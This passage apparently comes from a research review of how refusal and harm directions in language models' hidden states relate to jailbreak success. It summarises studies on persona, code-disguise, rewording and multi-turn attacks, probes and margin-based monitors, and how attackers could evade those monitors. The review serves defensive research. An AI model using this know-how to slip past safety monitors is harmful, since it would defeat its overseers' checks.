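The token position at which researchers read the hidden states affects which direction they find. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) take the refusal direction from the end of the prompt template, just before the answer begins. The same calculation at the last token of the user's request gives a harmfulness direction, which reflects whether the model recognises the request as harmful. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions are most alike around layer 12 and move apart in the late layers, from about 20 to 28, so a model can recognise harm without refusing.

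Chua and colleagues examined the hidden states at layer 27 under three kinds of successful attack. Under persona attacks, the hidden states still indicated harm but not refusal. Under attacks that disguise the request as code, they indicated neither and were close to those of harmless prompts. Under attacks that reword the request, they indicated refusal but not harm, yet the model complied. This last result contradicts the paper's summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. A margin measured only along that direction would also have wrongly predicted a refusal in this case.

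The harm signal often returned once the model had begun to answer. At the point where the signal peaked for each kind of attack, the hidden states for persona and rewording attacks resembled those for openly harmful prompts. The signal for code-based attacks was weaker but no longer looked harmless. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Its method inserts the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and reads the hidden states there. The further a harmful answer had progressed, the more clearly those states differed from the states for harmless answers.

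Chua and colleagues then trained models to activate both directions on harmful prompts. If $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the cosines between the hidden states and the two directions, the loss for a harmful prompt is

$$\max(0,\, c - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, c - p_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $c$ is the required margin. A cosine does not depend on the length of the hidden state, so the model cannot reduce this loss by making its hidden states longer. The full method applies the same kind of loss during the answer, and it also trains the model to write refusals and to stay close to its original behaviour on harmless prompts.

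The table compares HARC with ordinary refusal training on the same data and with representation bending, another method that reshapes the hidden states. Attack success is the average over four kinds of attack, and the last column gives the share of harmless but risky-sounding XSTest questions that the model refused.

| Model | Training | Attack success | Code-based attack only | Harmless questions refused |
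|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None added | 43.0% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary refusal training | 15.7% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 9.2% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Representation bending | 7.8% | 29.5% | 87.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None added | 63.2% | 41.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Ordinary refusal training | 25.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | HARC | 13.3% | 34.0% | 2.6% |
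| Qwen-2.5-7B | Representation bending | 1.9% | 2.5% | 100.0% |

This is good evidence that larger inner margins can help against attacks that do not adapt to the defence. Ordinary training on the same data achieved at least three quarters of the reduction but caused many more needless refusals. HARC did little against code-based attacks, probably because the hidden states contained almost no harm signal for the training to strengthen. The researchers did not test the method against attackers who knew about it and tried to avoid the two directions.

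Representation bending shows why the size of a refusal margin on harmful prompts means little by itself, since a model that refuses everything has a wide margin on every harmful request and is useless. The hard cases are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, Chao Chen and colleagues found that the two kinds of prompt formed separate groups at layer 13 but increasingly overlapped in later layers. They judged this from two-dimensional plots, so the groups may still be separate in the full 4,096-dimensional space.

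### Margins at every layer as a harm detector

A detector can also combine margins from all the layers. Sim and Park (*Geometry-Lite*, 2026) take the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and calculate three margins at each layer. The first compares its distances to the average harmful and average harmless hidden states, the second compares its distances to the nearest examples of each kind, and the third is the score of a linear classifier trained on labelled prompts. A small classifier then combines 39 summaries of these margins, such as the lowest value and the share of layers where the margin falls on the harmful side.

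Tests of the detector covered nine models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters and seven collections of prompts. When the training and test prompts came from the same collections, its AUROC was 0.955, compared with 0.941 for the best single layer. The position of the margins provided almost all the information. Seven summaries of position for each kind of margin reached 0.954 on their own, while summaries of how the margin changed from layer to layer reached only 0.900.

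Performance fell on the seven collections left out of the training data, where AUROC averaged 0.898. The next table gives the results for the three hardest, which contain real users' messages and prompts labelled by people.

| Margins used | AUROC, familiar collections | AUROC, three hardest new collections | Harmful prompts caught there with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to class averages | 0.883 | 0.837 | 37.5% |
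| Nearest examples | 0.942 | 0.789 | 20.2% |
| Trained linear boundary | 0.950 | 0.825 | 33.8% |
| All three | 0.955 | 0.821 | 29.1% |

The simplest margin, based on class averages, performed worst on familiar data but best on the hardest new data. Sim and Park also measured the gap between the average margins of harmful and harmless prompts, in units of the spread within each group. The gap shrank from 2.80 on the training collections to 0.85 on the three new ones for the trained boundaries, but only from 1.05 to 0.96 for the class averages. A wide margin from a trained probe may therefore partly reflect the probe's training data, which an attacker's prompt probably won't resemble.

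The labels in these tests record whether a prompt is harmful, not whether the model complied with it, so a detector's accuracy does not measure how well the model resists jailbreaks. The detector can recognise a harmful prompt that the model would have refused anyway. The model may also comply with a prompt even when its hidden states indicate that the prompt is harmful, as it did under the persona attacks, though the detector could still block such a prompt before the model answers.

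### One attack under different system prompts

Two studies allow a comparison between a model's behaviour on plain requests and its behaviour under attack. The first, *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The researchers prepared attacks for 50 harmful requests, using models with no special instructions. They then added one of five short personality descriptions to the system prompt, none of which mentioned safety, and sent the same attacks again.

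One kind of attack on Llama-2-7B succeeded on 2% of requests without a system prompt and on 58% when the system prompt described a conscientious person. The other four descriptions gave success rates of 10% to 44%. But the success rate of a different attack on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% without a system prompt to 2% with a description of an agreeable person. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one description raised the success rate. Ordinary role instructions that people had shared online had similar effects, with success rates between 10% and 86% for Llama-2-7B.

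Without an attack, none of the harmful requests succeeded under any of these conditions. Both the version that resisted 98% of the attacks and the one that resisted 42% would therefore have received a perfect score on a test of plain requests. Yuna Park and colleagues recorded only the outcomes of the plain requests, not their margins. The margins might have been more informative, since they may have differed between system prompts even though the model always refused.

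The size of the jump also depends on the test conditions. The 2% is one request out of 50, under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1, the same attack succeeded on 20% of requests without a system prompt, so it had probably already moved many of them close to the boundary. The jump from 2% to 58% was similar on a larger set of 520 requests from the same source, where the rate rose from 1.5% to 53.9%. But on two other collections of requests, the attack never succeeded against Llama-2-7B under any of the six conditions.

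The researchers also tested whether hidden states could predict if an attack would succeed. They used Llama-2-13B, where the attack succeeded on 6% to 38% of requests, depending on the system prompt. They collected the hidden state at the last token before the answer for 300 combinations of request and system prompt, then trained a linear probe on these states to distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. Its AUROC was 0.971 to 0.976, depending on the layer. The attack also succeeded more often under system prompts whose hidden states lay further towards the success side on average (correlation 0.94).

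On role instructions the probe had not seen in training, its AUROC fell to 0.890 and the correlation fell to 0.61. Each request appeared six times, and if versions of the same request were in both the training and test data, the probe may have gained part of its original accuracy by learning which requests were easy. Yuna Park and colleagues do not claim that the direction causes the outcome.

Despite these reservations, the probe performed well, but its input was a hidden state that already included the effects of the attack and the system prompt. It therefore measured which side of the boundary the attack had reached, and could not have given the same warning before the attacker sent anything.

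### How far an attack shifts the margin

The second study, *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026), measures the probability of a harmful answer before and after an attack. Its starting point is that a model that refuses under greedy decoding may still have a substantial chance of answering harmfully. The method follows a prompt's most likely continuations, branching into at most two tokens at each of eight steps, which gives at most 256 continuations. Another language model judges which of these are harmful, and the method adds up their probabilities. The total leaves out continuations the method didn't follow, so if the judge is right, it is a lower limit on the probability of a harmful continuation of that length.

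All four models in the main test refused all 100 harmful requests under greedy decoding. Kapoor and colleagues then put the requests into 18 known jailbreak templates and took the highest harmful probability for each request. The table gives the results as margins, $\log((1-q)/q)$, where $q$ is the average harmful probability over the requests and everything that is not harmful counts as a refusal. This margin generally differs from the average of the individual requests' margins.

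| Model | Harmful probability, plain request | Margin | Highest harmful probability, 18 templates | Margin | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002 | 6.2 | 0.144 | 1.8 | −4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.004 | 5.5 | 0.906 | −2.3 | −7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.004 | 5.5 | 0.907 | −2.3 | −7.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.211 | 1.3 | 0.782 | −1.3 | −2.6 |

On plain requests, Mistral-7B looks by far the most fragile and Qwen2.5-7B looks about as safe as Llama-3.1-8B. Under the templates, Qwen2.5-7B has a higher harmful probability than Mistral-7B, so their order reverses. The margin under attack is the plain margin plus the shift that the attack causes:

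$$M(x') = M(x) + \Delta.$$

The plain margin $M(x)$ would predict resistance well if the shift were small or about the same for every model. Here the shifts vary by 5.2 units across models and the plain margins by 4.9, so the plain margin alone does not predict resistance well. It is still somewhat informative, since Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest harmful probability in both conditions, but four models are too few to estimate how strong the relationship is.

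Kapoor and colleagues compared their estimates for the attacked prompts with the models' actual answers. They put 30 of the requests into each of the 18 templates and had every model answer each of the 540 resulting prompts 100 times. A different classifier judged whether the answers were harmful. The rank correlation between the estimated probability of a harmful answer and the share of harmful answers was 0.53 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.61 for Mistral-7B, 0.72 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B. The linear correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.83.

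These correlations are useful, but an eight-token continuation is too short to contain much harmful help. The judge's score mostly reflects whether the model has begun to comply, so the estimate has some of the same weaknesses as a first-token margin. A further experiment with automated searches for jailbreaks suggests that these weaknesses matter. Against a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters, 73.3% of the searches found at least one prompt that worked, but the prompt with the highest estimated harmful probability worked in only 31.7% of them. The gap was also large for the three other models tested.

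### Following the margin during an answer

A developer can stop an answer if the margin on the attacked prompt indicates that the attack is about to succeed. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) track a margin at every step of the answer, using one list of words typical of compliance and another of words typical of refusal. They average the ten highest logits within each list and subtract the refusal average from the compliance average, so a positive margin indicates compliance.

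Junyoung Park and colleagues tested four models against three kinds of attack, with 60 harmful requests for each combination. The average margin over the first five tokens distinguished successful attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.771. A classifier that combined 13 features of the margin's trajectory reached 0.826. In 40.0% of the failed attacks, the margin favoured compliance before the answer began but favoured refusal on average during the answer, compared with 7.7% of the successful attacks. Margin sizes were not comparable between models, so the researchers had to calibrate the margin for each model.

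A stopping rule based on when refusal words first overtook compliance words reduced the overall attack success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%, with no false alarms on plain harmless questions. The benefit depended heavily on the kind of attack. For attacks that wrap the request in fiction, the rule reduced success rates from between 38% and 80% to at most 8.3%. It stopped no attacks spread over several turns of conversation in any of the four models. One of those attacks had succeeded on 40% of requests.

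### What margins offer and what attackers control

Margins are worth measuring even though they do not conclusively show how well a model resists jailbreaks. Logit margins take almost no extra compute, because the model computes the logits anyway. They also distinguish barely refused requests from firmly refused ones, which a refusal rate counts the same. They can reveal a weakness before anyone has seen a harmful answer.

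The plain margin is directly relevant when a user repeats the same request. If every request had Mistral-7B's average harmful probability of 0.211, five sampled answers would include a harmful one 69% of the time. With Qwen2.5-7B's average of 0.004, they would do so only 2% of the time. Greedy decoding hides this difference. A developer with limited time for testing could reasonably start with the requests that have the smallest margins.

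However, attackers choose how far and in which direction they move a prompt. A margin of 5.5 protects against every attack that shifts it by less than 5.5, but nobody has a useful upper limit on how far a rewording can shift it. Edit-based certificates cover only a few changed words, and the limits from optimal transport assume that the attacker's budget is known. Even the 18 templates in Kapoor and colleagues' test, which were fixed in advance, shifted the margin of Qwen2.5-7B by 7.8, and an attacker who adapts to the model may shift it further.

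Choosing a direction also helps attackers avoid detection. A monitor can only measure the margins its designers thought of, and the tests above include attacks that leave those margins almost unchanged, such as harmful requests disguised as code. None of these detectors has a proven limit on how often an attacker who knows how it works could evade it. Accuracy on known attacks is therefore weaker evidence than the same accuracy on rounding errors, which do not adapt.

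Testing a model with real attacks is a more direct way to estimate its resistance. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) tried to identify the most vulnerable quarter of 79 models from their answers to 50 of 2,622 prompts. They combined each model's attack success rate on those 50 prompts with the known success rates of models that gave similar answers. The average precision was 0.94, compared with about 0.25 for guessing. The success rate on the 50 prompts received 84% of the weight, so the prediction relied mostly on a small trial of the attacks themselves.

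Helm and colleagues did not compare their method with margins. They found that harmless prompts were about as useful as typical harmful ones for placing a model among similar models. A model's behaviour without an attack can therefore tell researchers something about its resistance, at least when they already know how similar models fared under the same attacks. A new kind of attack could change how the models rank.

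An average can also look reassuring when most requests are vulnerable, because an attacker needs only one effective prompt, as Helm and colleagues point out. Llama-3.1-8B had the widest margin of Kapoor and colleagues' four models, both on plain requests and under the templates. Yet it gave at least one harmful answer to 23 of the 30 requests, with 18 templates and 100 sampled answers for each.
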